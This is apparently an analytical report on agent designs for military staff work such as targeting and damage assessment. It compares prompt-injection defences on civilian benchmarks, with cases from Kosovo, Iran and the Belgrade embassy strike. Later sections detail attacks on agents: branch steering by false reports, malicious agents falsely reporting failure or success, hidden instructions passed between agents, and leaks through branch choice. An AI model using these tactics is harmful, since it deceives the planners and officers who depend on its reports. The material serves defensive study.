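Phase I damage assessment fits a fixed plan well because its answers come from short lists. Analysts rate a building as undamaged, lightly damaged, moderately damaged, severely damaged or destroyed, and rate their confidence as confirmed, probable or possible. That makes 15 combinations, so each assessment carries at most about 3.9 bits of information.

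Before evidence arrives, staffs can estimate the result from past performance and update it as each stage of the attack succeeds. Suppose an aircraft has a 95 per cent chance of reaching its target, a 98 per cent chance of releasing its weapon properly and a 90 per cent chance of hitting, and that a hit destroys the target 85 per cent of the time:

P(destroyed) = 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.71

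Once the crew reports a proper release, the estimate rises to 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77 per cent. Video of a hit raises it to 85 per cent. The figures are invented, but each report only replaces a value in a fixed calculation.

The re-attack recommendation is the clearest written branch in the whole process. Staffs generally don't recommend a second attack on Phase I information alone, but a confirmed miss is an exception. The commander may then authorise one, depending on the target's priority and the weapons available. With invented tool names, that becomes:

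```
damage, confidence = reader("What did the weapon do to the target?",
                            strike_reports, answer=(DAMAGE, CONFIDENCE))

if damage == "missed" and confidence == "confirmed":
    if high_priority(target) and weapon_available(target):
        propose_reattack(target)
    else:
        nominate_for_later_order(target)
elif confidence == "possible":
    request_second_look(target)
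```

The program works because the staff has already approved the target and planned how to strike it. The new information shows only that the first attempt failed, and an officer still authorises the second.

A better program would also account for why the weapon missed. Munitions effectiveness assessment, which runs alongside BDA, compares a weapon's actual results with the predicted ones and recommends changes to the weapon, the fuse or the tactics. If smoke blocked the bomb's laser guidance, an identical attack may fail the same way. The planner can list common causes, each with an alternative weapon, and send unexplained misses to a person. The program should also refer any sign of civilian harm to a person, because BDA includes collateral damage and the response depends on what happened.

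Timing also limits the branch. Suppose a crew strikes the battery on Monday morning, and that afternoon a Phase II report recommends another attack. The staff is already writing Tuesday's order, so the recommendation would most naturally enter target development for Wednesday's. If the battery can be repaired by Tuesday, the second attack has to be unscheduled and use an aircraft diverted from another task.

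### Kosovo and the missing term

The calculation of hits and kills does not account for decoys. If one in three of the vehicles that crews attack is a decoy, the chance that a filmed hit destroyed a real vehicle falls from 85 per cent to about 57 per cent (0.85 × 2/3), even if every crew report is accurate.

NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 shows how far such counts can drift. Estimates of Yugoslav losses fell sharply as investigators looked more closely:

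| Losses | Pentagon, June 1999 | NATO review, September 1999 | Evidence on the ground, as Newsweek reported in May 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | About 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | About 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | About 450 | 389 | 20 |

Newsweek took the lowest figures from an unpublished US Air Force report. It also described Yugoslav decoys, including a bridge made of plastic sheeting and artillery pieces made of logs on old truck wheels. The Pentagon rejected the magazine's conclusions and defended NATO's review, which had combined site visits with cockpit video and other intelligence. Yugoslav forces had also had time to remove wrecks. So 14 tanks is probably too low a count of losses and 120 was too high, but the true number is still uncertain.

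An agent with a fixed plan would have added up the crew reports and produced the June figures without an error message. An agent free to replan would have done the same unless it detected signs that the reports might be wrong. A fixed plan can include a better rule, such as counting a vehicle as destroyed only if a second type of sensor supports the crew's report. The joint publication similarly warns analysts to consider whether the enemy has used camouflage or deception to hide or exaggerate damage.

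The step that narrowed the range required people on the ground after the war, so no program could have written it. For this reason, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend sending teams of engineers, tacticians and intelligence analysts to strike sites. They want staffs to plan these visits before the fighting ends because the evidence disappears quickly.

### What a target can still do

In a functional assessment, analysts judge whether the target can still do its job. They infer this from the physical damage and everything else they know, then estimate how long the enemy would need to repair or replace what was lost. The estimate depends on spare parts, backup systems, the pace of operations and the enemy's determination. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that analysts often have little information to work from.

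Preparation can make some damage assessment routine. Before a strike, staffs are supposed to establish what the target normally does and which parts it can't do without. They also choose indicators of damage and decide which sensor could detect a change, when to look and what the change would mean. Defense agencies have written guides to assessing functional damage to electric power, transport routes, fuel and telecommunications. An agent assessing a power station could follow such a guide as a contingency plan, for example by checking whether nearby towns are lit at night.

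The battery is harder to assess. Suppose the strike burns out its radar vehicle and the signal stops. Phase I is simple, because the vehicle is confirmed destroyed. But the launchers may still work if they can aim using a neighbouring battery's radar. The analyst would need to know whether the two units have a data link, whether the neighbour has moved closer, and whether the train carried a spare radar. If he learns that the destroyed vehicle was the training radar, each of those searches changes. When the vehicle is intact, a silent radar is also weak evidence of damage, since a crew that survives a near miss has good reason to switch it off.

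Re-attack and functional assessment therefore place different demands on an agent. The plan already contains the action for a re-attack, and a short answer determines whether to repeat it. Functional assessment often requires information from a place nobody thought to check before the strike, and where to look depends on how the particular target works.

The dispute over damage to Iran's nuclear sites shows the same problem on a national scale. On 22 June 2025, US B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large penetrating bombs on the uranium enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine launched cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. President Trump announced that the enrichment facilities were "completely and totally obliterated". Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said all three sites had suffered extremely severe damage but a final assessment would take time.

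Within days, news organisations reported a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. The administration stressed that the agency had expressed low confidence in it. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, then cited new intelligence that several key facilities had been destroyed and would take years to rebuild. The Pentagon's spokesman later put the setback at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

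These statements sound more contradictory than they are, because they answer different questions:

- Physical damage. Satellite images showed holes in the mountain above Fordow, but not the underground hall where the centrifuges stood.
- Functional damage. Grossi expected very significant damage there, because centrifuges are highly sensitive to vibration. That was an inference from how the machines work.
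- The target system. Iran's remaining ability depended on spare centrifuges, on any undeclared workshops and on about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors could no longer account for.

The CIA based its judgment partly on a source that the first assessment hadn't used. Inspectors could have settled other points, but Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in early July. Trucks had also appeared at Fordow shortly before the strike, which raised the question of what they had carried away. Tracing them would have required a new search, with each step depending on where the trucks had gone.

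The disagreement was partly about evidence, but officials also had strong political reasons to prefer one answer. An agent drafting the assessment would take its request from people with those preferences. No defence against prompt injection would protect the assessment from their influence, because such defences treat the user as trusted.

### A verdict for each stage

This analysis combines public doctrine with civilian agent designs, and no published trial has tested its judgments. It assumes that people authorise every use of force.

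| Stage | What new information usually changes | What can call for a new step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A branch | The object fits no known type | Contingency plan, with unknowns going to an analyst |
| Fix | Values, then a branch | Sources contradict each other in an unlisted way | Contingency plan that requires a second type of sensor |
| Track | Values | The target disappears among many possible exits | Fixed loop with a limit on attempts |
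| Target | A branch | No listed option passes every check | Contingency plan, then a fresh plan on an officer's request |
| Engage | A branch: continue or stop | Nothing should | Fixed plan that can only stop |
| Physical damage (BDA I) | Values from a short list | The damage looks staged | Fixed plan with a second-source rule |
| Re-attack recommendation | A branch | The miss has no known cause | Contingency plan that ends in a proposal |
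| Functional damage (BDA II) | The steps, except for well-studied types of target | Nearly every unfamiliar target | Replanning, by analysts or by an agent that can search but not task sensors or weapons |
| Target system (BDA III) | The steps, and sometimes the question | Missing material, hidden sites, the enemy's decisions | Analysts lead, and agents gather and compare reports |
| Exploiting captured material | The steps | Every new lead | Replanning, away from live operations |

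The conclusion that a contingency plan is tolerable at the fix step is the least certain. It depends on how often sources contradict each other, and a capable enemy will try to create contradictions. It also relies on having time to check the target with a second sensor. When one aircraft can find, identify and strike a target by itself, doctrine allows a much shorter approval process, and a hurried crew may skip that check.

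## How much usefulness is lost when replanning is forbidden

The verdicts in the last two sections favour fixed or contingency plans for most staff tasks, although nearly every row of those tables also names an event that would call for a new step. The cost of forbidding replanning depends on how often such events occur and how many of the affected tasks fail. Utility here means the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking. The expected loss is

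*L* = Σₜ *s*ₜ × (*U*ₜ − *R*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the share of tasks of type *t*, *U*ₜ is the utility of an unrestricted agent on that type, and *R*ₜ is the utility of the restricted one.

Four civilian benchmarks supply figures for parts of this formula. They differ most in how many of their tasks need replanning.

| Benchmark | Ordinary tasks | Length | Tasks that need replanning | Restricted designs tested |
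|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 97 | 3.5 steps on average | 6 | CaMeL |
| AgentDyn | 60 | 7.1 steps on average | 60 | CaMeL |
| OSWorld | 369 | Up to 15 steps in these tests | No count | NOVA |
| Cintra | 14 | No figure | 14 | Kaer, ControlValve |

### AgentDojo and the six tasks

Most AgentDojo tasks are short enough to plan from the request alone. For example, "Pay the bill bill-december-2023.txt" takes two steps, reading the file and sending the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of the 97 tasks as needing dynamic planning, so a design that can't replan can lose at most about 6 percentage points for that reason.

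*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's utility loss on AgentDojo as "comparatively modest". Few AgentDojo tasks need replanning, so a modest loss there is weak evidence that fixed plans suit longer or less predictable work. Even an agent that replans perfectly could gain only those six points, so AgentDojo can't show that replanning is worth its risks either.

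A fixed-plan agent can lose more than 6 points, because tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to replanning. In the CaMeLoT tests described earlier, which used a small model as planner, 39 of the 97 tasks failed under both CaMeL and its extension. Only six tasks were replanning tasks, so at least 33 of these failures had another cause, such as a poor plan or a strict policy. The tests did not include an unprotected run for comparison, so some of the 33 might have failed without any defence.

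Xiang and colleagues point to an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack, a workplace chat service, and add her to the channels named in a message. A planner can foresee the steps, but nobody can write a policy that permits only her username and those channels until the agent has read the message.

Better models may reduce these other losses. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to systems in which agents call other agents, and tested it with five models of differing ability. The extension lowered utility, but the loss tended to be smaller for better models and was modest for the strongest. One of their two benchmarks extends AgentDojo, so it probably also has too few tasks that need replanning.

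### A zero on AgentDyn

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to address that shortage. All 60 tasks require the agent to adapt as it works, for example when a checkout page tells it to log in first. The average task involves three applications, compared with 1.4 in AgentDojo.

They report severe drops in utility for defences that depend on an initial plan. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark paper, cites their finding that CaMeL had zero utility with every model they tried, with or without an attack. The tasks are feasible, since an undefended DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent completed 70 per cent of them in the ActGuard tests.

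A score of exactly zero suggests that something besides the ban on replanning went wrong. *AutoDojo* classes 18 of the same 60 requests as fully specified, 30 as leaving a detail open and 12 as leaving the action open. Even a rigid plan should complete a few of the 18, and a good planner could foresee a login page. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn runs because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. If the original runs lacked such policies, that may partly explain the zero. The result is best read as a worst case, in which all the tasks need replanning and nobody has adapted the defence to them.

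### Five tries on OSWorld

OSWorld's 369 tasks use ordinary desktop software, such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Scripts check the results of all but 30 tasks. The benchmark counts those 30, which no script can check, as successes by default.

Foerster and colleagues say that NOVA keeps up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models. That figure is the best of five tries on a set of 109 tasks, and on a single try NOVA completed 31 of them, or 28 per cent.

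The team chose the tasks by running Claude Sonnet 4.5 without protection, once per task and with a limit of 15 steps. It solved 109 of the 339 tasks that a script can check. Those became the Claude set, so the unprotected agent scores 100 per cent on it by construction. The team built two more sets in the same way from the tasks solved by two smaller models, OpenCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

| Task set | Unprotected, one try | NOVA, one try | NOVA, best of several |
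|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 of 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%), five tries |
| Solved by unprotected OpenCUA-32B | 76 of 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%), five tries |
| Solved by unprotected UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 of 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%), five tries |
| All 339 checkable tasks, with UI-TARS | 60 (18%) | 51 (15%) | 77 (23%), three tries |

On the full benchmark, including the 30 automatic successes, the unprotected models scored 37.7 per cent (Claude), 28.7 per cent (OpenCUA) and 24.4 per cent (UI-TARS).

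The 57 per cent overstates NOVA's performance, as any five-try score does, but the 28 per cent somewhat understates it. Unprotected Claude probably solved some of the 109 tasks by luck and would miss a few on a second run. Those tasks also exclude any that NOVA could solve and unprotected Claude could not.

The step limit also affects the comparison. With 50 steps instead of 15, the published score for unprotected Claude is 58.1 per cent. The set leaves out tasks Claude needs more than 15 steps to solve, and a plan written in advance probably does worst on long tasks. The set also has few tasks that move between applications, as an agent does when it goes from a report database to imagery to a request form. Unprotected Claude solved only 7 of the 100 checkable multi-application tasks, so only those 7 entered the set, and NOVA solved 4 of them in five tries.

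The last row of the table is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, since it covers every checkable task with one try for each system. NOVA solved 9 fewer of the 339 tasks, a loss of less than 3 points. But UI-TARS is a small model that solves few of these tasks anyway, and the restricted agent had a much better planner than the unrestricted one, because under NOVA a frontier model writes the plan and UI-TARS only reads the screen. The paper's claim that NOVA improves small models by up to 19 per cent is based on comparing three tries with NOVA to one without it.

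Repeated tries help less than they would if failures were random, because plans written in advance keep failing on some tasks, however many the planner writes. If every try on the Claude set had an independent 28 per cent chance of success, five tries would solve about 81 per cent of the tasks (1 − 0.716⁵). In fact, five tries solved 57 per cent, and 20 tries solved about 73 per cent.

Foerster and colleagues also measured how much the branches contribute. On the UI-TARS set, the version with NOVA completed 25 of 60 tasks on one try, and the version without it completed 4, so good contingencies recovered about a third of the set. But the team developed its advice partly by studying successful plans on OSWorld, so the gain may be smaller on software it hadn't studied.

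Another comparison tests a limited kind of replanning, using an adapted version of FIDES whose planner wrote one step at a time and could see yes-or-no answers about the screen. On the same 60 tasks, this version completed 20 in one try and 40 within five, much like NOVA's 25 and 39. Running it on a 17-task sample cost $76, against $5.40 for the plan written in advance. The yes-or-no answers apparently gave the planner little information that a good set of branches hadn't already covered.

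### Fourteen tasks built to break a plan

Mallick and colleagues created Cintra to test replanning directly. Each of its 14 tasks is an ordinary request with an obstacle that the request doesn't mention. The obstacles fall into three types:

- Agent reliability (5 tasks). An agent or tool fails partway. In one task, the agents have to extract fields from 12 invoices, but the default document reader is broken.
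- Unknown requirements (5 tasks). The necessary steps, agents or order become clear only during the work. One task is to fix a software build in which each repair exposes the next error.
- Unknown data (4 tasks). Nobody knows at the start where the data is or what form it takes. In one task, two tables have to be joined although they write the same identifiers in different formats.

The last example resembles matching two intelligence databases that name the same enemy unit differently, although that comparison is an inference.

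The team ran each task five times with honest agents, for 70 benign trials per system and model. For the attack trials, it made the agent that reads files malicious and gave it one of 14 objectives, such as running a planted script or ending the task early. It paired each objective with every task that had the necessary agents and resources, then ran each of the 164 pairs five times, for 820 trials. Robustness is the share of those trials in which the attacker's objective failed.

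The main systems compared with Kaer were Magentic-One and ControlValve. Magentic-One has no defence, and its orchestrator reads every agent's reply and replans at every step. ControlValve adds two checks to the same orchestrator, both written before the task starts. A grammar lists the permitted sequences of agents, and a set of rules limits the instructions each agent may receive. ControlValve is the closest to a fixed plan in this test, but its orchestrator still reads the replies and decides what to ask next within those limits. The team also tested a version of Kaer in which failed agents explain the failure in free text.

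These are the results with gpt-5.6-sol, in per cent:

| System | Utility: agent reliability | Utility: unknown requirements | Utility: unknown data | Utility: all tasks | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92 | 44 | 55 | 64.3 | 92.3 |
| Kaer with free text | 96 | 64 | 60 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Magentic-One | 96 | 80 | 100 | 91.4 | 35.0 |
| ControlValve | 48 | 44 | 75 | 54.3 | 69.8 |

Kaer loses almost nothing when a tool breaks, because the planner needs only a short failure report to try again or use another agent. It scores 36 points lower than Magentic-One on unknown requirements and 45 points lower on unknown data.

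ControlValve does badly when a tool breaks, because its checks reject agents and instructions that become necessary only during the work. On unknown data it beats Kaer by 20 points, and a likely reason is that its orchestrator can read what the agents found. Intelligence fusion probably suffers more from Kaer's limits on what the planner can know than from ControlValve's limits on which steps can run, because so much of it depends on the results of the last search.

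The free-text version recovers 20 points on unknown requirements but only 5 on unknown data, so most of the loss on unknown data must come from something other than the short failure reports. One cause is an incomplete initial plan. When the task was to summarise a month of customer complaints, the plan left out some of the places where complaints were stored, and Kaer never replanned because every subtask reported success.

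Most of ControlValve's loss of utility comes from its rules. Removing them but keeping the grammar raised utility from 54.3 to 75.7 per cent and lowered robustness from 69.8 to 42.2 per cent. The grammar, which limits the sequence of agents, lowered utility by about 16 points compared with Magentic-One, and the rules, which limit the agents' instructions, lowered it by another 21.

The gaps change a good deal with the model:

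| Model | Kaer: utility | ControlValve: utility | Magentic-One: utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 64.3% | 54.3% | 91.4% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 65.7% | 34.3% | 78.6% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 41.4% | 54.3% | 84.3% |

On deepseek-v4-pro, most of Kaer's failed benign trials ended in a wrong answer, which utility counts the same as a task that stops. In about a third of the failures, every agent had reported success. When the team had a model check each output reported as successful before the work continued, Kaer's score rose from 29 to 38 of the 70 trials, the same as ControlValve's.

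With only 14 tasks, each is worth 7 points of the overall score, and a single unknown-data task is worth 25 points of its column. Running each task five times shows how much results vary by chance but doesn't test a wider range of tasks. Kaer solved the same 8 tasks on both gpt-5.6 models and rarely completed the other 6. The margin of error on Kaer's 64.3 per cent would be about 11 points if the 70 trials were independent, and about 25 if the five runs of each task always agreed. The difference between a 36-point and a 45-point gap therefore means little, though the large gap between Kaer and Magentic-One on the two unknown types appears with most of the models.

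### An illustrative staff mix

Cintra's overall scores would apply to a headquarters only if every task there hit an obstacle. Suppose instead that 20 per cent of a staff's tasks have unknown requirements, 10 per cent have unknown data, and the other 70 per cent have fixed steps on which a restricted agent loses nothing. These shares are invented. With the gpt-5.6-sol results, Kaer's expected loss against Magentic-One is

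*L* = 0.20 × (80 − 44) + 0.10 × (100 − 55) = 7.2 + 4.5 = 11.7 points

or about one task in nine. The same calculation for the other models and for ControlValve gives:

| Model | Expected loss, Kaer | Expected loss, ControlValve |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 11.7 points | 9.7 points |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.7 points | 14.1 points |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 12.7 points | 10.5 points |

Cintra has no strict fixed plan, but the formula limits how much one could lose. A strict fixed plan that failed every task of the two unknown types would lose 0.20 × 80 + 0.10 × 100, or 26 points, with gpt-5.6-sol. By that calculation, Kaer's restricted replanning recovers a little over half of the worst possible loss.

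The assumption that fixed-step tasks lose nothing is optimistic. If a restricted agent lost 5 points on them, perhaps because of strict policies, its total loss would rise by 0.70 × 5, or 3.5 points. Tool failures would also increase the loss. If a tool failed in 10 per cent of all tasks, all of them previously counted as fixed-step, Kaer's loss with gpt-5.6-sol would rise only to 12.1 points, while ControlValve's would reach 14.5. A headquarters with unreliable networks would therefore rank the two designs differently from one where the tools usually work.

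Stronger models may raise or lower the loss. A better planner foresees more, which reduces the loss, but a better unrestricted agent also completes more of the tasks that a fixed plan can't. On OSWorld, Claude lost much more than the small UI-TARS model, which had little usefulness to lose.

### A test on staff tasks

None of these benchmarks contains a military staff task, so the shares in the formula are guesses, and the gaps come from small civilian simulations. A two-stage test could replace both.

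The first stage needs no agent. For a few weeks, staff sections would log every request they might give to one. Before opening any incoming material, an officer would write down the steps he expected to take. Afterwards he would record whether the work needed a step that wasn't on his list, and whether the cause was a failed tool, an unknown requirement or unknown data. A second officer would independently mark a sample, because people tend to remember their plans as better than they were. The log would show the share of tasks that needed a new step for each cause. If only 4 per cent of tasks needed a new step, forbidding replanning could lower the completion rate by at most 4 percentage points for that reason, as with the six tasks in AgentDojo.

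The second stage would measure the gaps. The organisers would build mock tools and invented reports in the proportions that the log showed, and run several designs on the same tasks:

- an ordinary agent that replans freely
- a strict fixed plan
- a contingency plan
- replanning through fixed reports
- replanning with a check on each action
- a staff team without an agent

All the agents should use the same model, unlike in the UI-TARS comparison. The people who write the planner's standing instructions shouldn't see the test tasks. Officers playing the enemy should write some of the obstacles.

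Each task would have a clean version, a version with injected instructions, and a version with a false report that contains no instruction. Cintra already pairs benign and attack trials from the same starting state, but its attacks rely almost entirely on injected instructions and include nothing like a decoy or a staged radio message.

The main score should come from a single attempt. It should separate tasks the agent completed correctly, tasks it handed back, and tasks it finished with a wrong answer. An answer that arrives after the commander's deadline should count as a failure. The organisers should also record how many minutes of staff time each design used, because a design that hands back every hard task can look safe while leaving most of the work to people.

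Such a test would need far more tasks than Cintra has. If two designs differ by 10 points and disagree on a fifth of the tasks, a standard calculation for paired results shows that about 150 different tasks are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Repeating a few tasks many times would not be a substitute.

The staff should decide before the test how large a loss it would accept and whether to count all tasks equally or weight them by importance, because a 2-point loss under equal counting could consist entirely of failed investigations.

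## What a fixed plan does against false information

A staff that forbids replanning completes fewer tasks but gains protection from hidden instructions. Critics can answer that an enemy who can lie to an agent has little need to give it orders. In the three-branch battery program, a false message sends the satellite to Site B just as an injected command would, even though the planner wrote every step that runs.

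### Steering a plan that nobody has changed

Foerster and colleagues distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Isolating the planner provides the first but not the second, so untrusted data can still manipulate the details of tool calls or the answers that decide between branches.

Branch steering exploits the gap. Suppose a plan contains a set of branches *B*, and the reader's answer *r* makes the program run the branch β(*r*). Let *r*₀ be the answer that accurate information would have produced. The enemy has steered the plan if he brings about a different answer *r*₁ such that

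β(*r*₁) ≠ β(*r*₀), with both branches in *B*.

The program then takes an action the planner allowed, but in circumstances where the planner intended a different one. An action outside *B* would be a hijacking, which control-flow integrity rules out. If a false grid reference only fills a blank in the branch that would have run anyway, a value is wrong but nobody has steered the plan. Foerster and colleagues use the term a little more broadly, to include false readings that send a click to the wrong place.

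A strict fixed plan has one path, so nobody can steer it. Each branch a planner adds lets the agent adapt to one more situation but also gives the enemy one more outcome to aim for. The planner can limit the damage by leaving harmful actions out of the branches or by requiring several tests before each one. According to Foerster and colleagues, steering gets harder as the attacker has to coordinate more false readings and know the plan more exactly. An attacker needs one false reading to misuse a routine that appears in almost every plan, such as closing a pop-up, but several to misuse a plan to transfer money.

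One experiment suggests that hostile text seldom changes a model's choice from a fixed list. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that can only choose among the options it receives and assign each a probability. They rebuilt 510 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, each with a hidden request to choose an option the user didn't want. Jev chose that option in 9 cases, or 1.8 per cent. When the attacker could see the probabilities and revise the text 24 times, the success rate rose to 3.5 per cent.

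Most of the successful attacks came in cases where Jev was nearly undecided beforehand or the attacker had written most of what Jev read. One attack succeeded in the 468 cases with neither feature. Intelligence work often has both, since analysts read documents captured from the enemy and reports that conflict. The attacks also asked for actions unrelated to the user's task, whereas a lie about the battery answers the question the reader has to settle. The low success rates are therefore weak evidence about how well Jev resists deception.

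### The plan as a target for deception

US joint doctrine defines military deception as misleading enemy decision-makers so that they act, or fail to act, in ways that help the deceiver's mission. Planners work backwards through a sequence the doctrine calls "see, think, do". They decide what the enemy commander should do, what he would have to believe to do it, and what he would have to see to believe it.

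People act on their beliefs in ways that are hard to predict, since they may hesitate, ask a colleague or do something odd. A contingency plan sets the response in code, so an enemy who guesses the plan can get the same action every time by supplying the right observation. But he can't get any action that the plan doesn't contain, while a misled commander might do almost anything.

The doctrine describes two types of deception, which affect the battery program differently. Ambiguity-decreasing deception makes the enemy confident of something false. A convincing story about Site B would satisfy the program's second test and move the satellite there. Ambiguity-increasing deception surrounds the truth with contradictory possibilities. If the reports place the battery everywhere, both tests fail and the program requests its wide-area radar search, which uses up a scarce sensor and may reveal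 its position. An enemy can therefore also target the fallback branch, which planners may give the least thought.

Magruder's principle, a maxim of military deception doctrine, holds that it is easier to strengthen what an enemy already believes than to change it. The collection manager asks the agent to confirm that the battery is still at Site A, so the easiest deception is to make it appear that the battery hasn't moved. A decoy left at Site A would pass the program's first test, and the program would stop searching.

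Another maxim is named after R. V. Jones, who led British scientific intelligence in the Second World War. Jones's dilemma is that deception becomes harder as the target gains more sources of information, but more convincing as the deceiver controls more of them. The staff usually defend against deception by corroborating reports, which depends on finding a source that the enemy doesn't control.

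Foerster and colleagues found that extra checks can fail when the sources aren't separate. They tested two against branch steering on web pages. The first compared the reader's description of the screen with the page's code. It caught a fake pop-up in a simple advertisement but missed it in a type of advertisement that lets the advertiser change that code too. The second used another model to judge the same screen. That model couldn't tell fake pop-ups from real ones without rejecting many legitimate pages, and altered images got past it even at its strictest setting.

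Both checks took a second look at material the attacker had written, so neither was an independent source.

### Formal verdicts on three plans

Dongol gives the most rigorous account of how a branch lets an attacker past a fixed plan's safeguards. He compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and runtime checks, but whose model never obeys outsiders. The real agent is "relatively secure" if anything an attacker can learn through it would also be revealed by the reference agent on some input. A calendar assistant that sends its user's free times to anyone who requests a meeting meets this definition, because the reference agent does that too.

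Dongol checked the verdicts with Isabelle/HOL, software that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. An AI model helped write the proofs. Three of his examples use a planner and a separate reader. The reader sees both the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, who controls the reader's answers.

| Example | What the plan does with the reader's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Sends it to the attacker as a reply | Leaks |
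| Labels, no branch | Tries to send it, but the runtime check refuses because the answer came partly from private notes | Secure |
| Labels and a branch | Sends the number 1 if the answer says one thing and 0 if it says another | Leaks |

In the second example, nothing the reader writes can get out, whatever the attacker makes it write, unless the attacker can see refused requests and their contents. However, the check also refuses honest replies.

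In the third example, the planner wrote both numbers and neither is secret, so each passes the check. But the attacker has made the reader's answer depend on the notes, so he learns one fact about them from which number arrives. The check misses this leak because the labels track the data and not the choice between the numbers.

Dongol modelled CaMeL's normal mode and left its strict mode for future work. Strict mode also labels values according to the conditions that led to them, which should close this channel.

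His theorems cover leaks, not agents that act wrongly without revealing anything. Applying them to false reports is an inference, but labels seem to miss the enemy's influence through such reports for the same reason. In the first battery program, the grid reference for Site B came from the reports, so it carried an untrusted label that a policy could act on. In the three-branch program, the planner typed "Site B", so the place counts as trusted even when a hostile message alone caused the program to choose it. A rule that every location must come from a trusted source would block the first program but allow the second. To catch the second, a staff would need labels on conditions or a rule that no branch may depend on a single hostile source.

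The leak could also occur in a headquarters. If the reader sees friendly positions along with an enemy message, and the enemy can see which of three sensors responds, one run can reveal up to log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits. Keeping secrets from any reader whose answer selects a visible action would prevent this.

### What still works against Kaer

Kaer prevents hostile text from reaching its planner, but attacks still succeeded in 63 of 820 trials with gpt-5.6-sol. Mallick and colleagues traced the successes to three causes, none of which involved the planner reading the attacker's instructions.

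The first is a false failure report, in which a malicious agent claims to lack a needed capability. The planner sensibly gives the subtask to another agent, which may be the one the attacker wanted. The fixed list limits what an agent can report but doesn't ensure that the report is true.

In another attack, the agent does nothing but reports success with a bland message, and the orchestrator carries on. Magentic-One blocked every such attack with this model because its orchestrator could detect that something was missing. Kaer's planner never receives the outputs, so it can't detect the missing work.

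The last is an instruction hidden in the output of a successful subtask and passed to the next agent. If that agent obeys, it acts with its own permissions, and the plan never changes.

The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, with gpt-5.6-sol for one objective of each type. The last row is an attack on the planning itself.

| Attacker's objective | Kaer | Magentic-One | ControlValve |
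|---|---|---|---|
| Have a subtask given to a chosen agent (false failure) | 23 | 91 | 46 |
| Leave work undone without anyone noticing (skipped work) | 34 | 0 | 17 |
| Lock a database (instruction in an output) | 20 | 90 | 5 |
| End the task early | 0 | 70 | 59 |

The output check that Mallick and colleagues added to Kaer raised its utility with deepseek-v4-pro and also reduces these weaknesses. A model compares the output with the instruction and the inputs, then accepts it or names conditions from the same fixed list. Mallick and colleagues tested the check with a malicious agent that always claimed success. The check raised the share of attacks blocked from 86.6 to 96.8 per cent with gpt-5.6-sol and from 87.0 to 96.8 per cent with gpt-5.6-terra. With deepseek-v4-pro, successful attacks fell to about a sixth of the earlier number.

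The checking model reads hostile text, so an attacker can try to persuade it. The team argues that this gives the attacker no new influence over the planner. If the attacker persuades the model to accept a bad output, Kaer behaves as it did without the check. If the attacker persuades it to reject an output, the planner receives only conditions that the agent itself could have reported. This seems right, and it also explains most of the remaining attacks, in which the check rejects the output and the planner reassigns the subtask to the agent the attacker wanted.

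The check can detect that an agent didn't do its work, but not that the information it was given is false. A report agent that reads the intercept and correctly states that "an enemy message places the battery at Site B" has done its job, and the check should accept its answer whether or not the message is true. Staffs have a similar problem with people. An officer can ask for a photograph to catch a patrol leader who reports a road clear without having driven it, but the photograph won't show a well-buried mine.

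### The embassy in Belgrade

Fixed plans rely on trusted data, which can be wrong even if no enemy has tampered with it. On the night of 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo campaign, a US B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 people.

Thomas Pickering, the under secretary of state, presented the official US explanation in Beijing that June, and George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, gave his account to a House committee in July. According to them, the CIA had meant to nominate as a target the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency about 300 metres away. Officials had the agency's correct street address but no map that showed the building. They estimated its position by comparing house numbers on nearby streets, a land navigation method that Tenet called inappropriate for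 precision targeting.

Reviewers should have caught the error, but the embassy had moved to the site in 1996, and none of the databases they used to check targets had its new location. Three maps, including a US government map from 1997, didn't show it either. Tenet said that nobody who might have recognised the building was consulted. One intelligence officer doubted that it was the agency's headquarters and told colleagues, but nobody stopped the strike. China rejected the American explanation as unconvincing.

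According to the official account, every source was American. An agent like CaMeL would have labelled the address, maps and databases as trusted, and its policies would have approved their use. A model checker could have confirmed that the plan compared the target with the list of protected sites before any strike. That comparison took place in 1999, but it found nothing because the list was wrong. Checking several databases added little because they had the same gap.

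Free replanning would not have reliably corrected the error, because an agent that consulted the same databases would have found the same answer. The embassy's address was available in ordinary public sources, but outsiders write those sources. An agent that ignored all untrusted data would therefore have excluded the information that could have prevented the strike.

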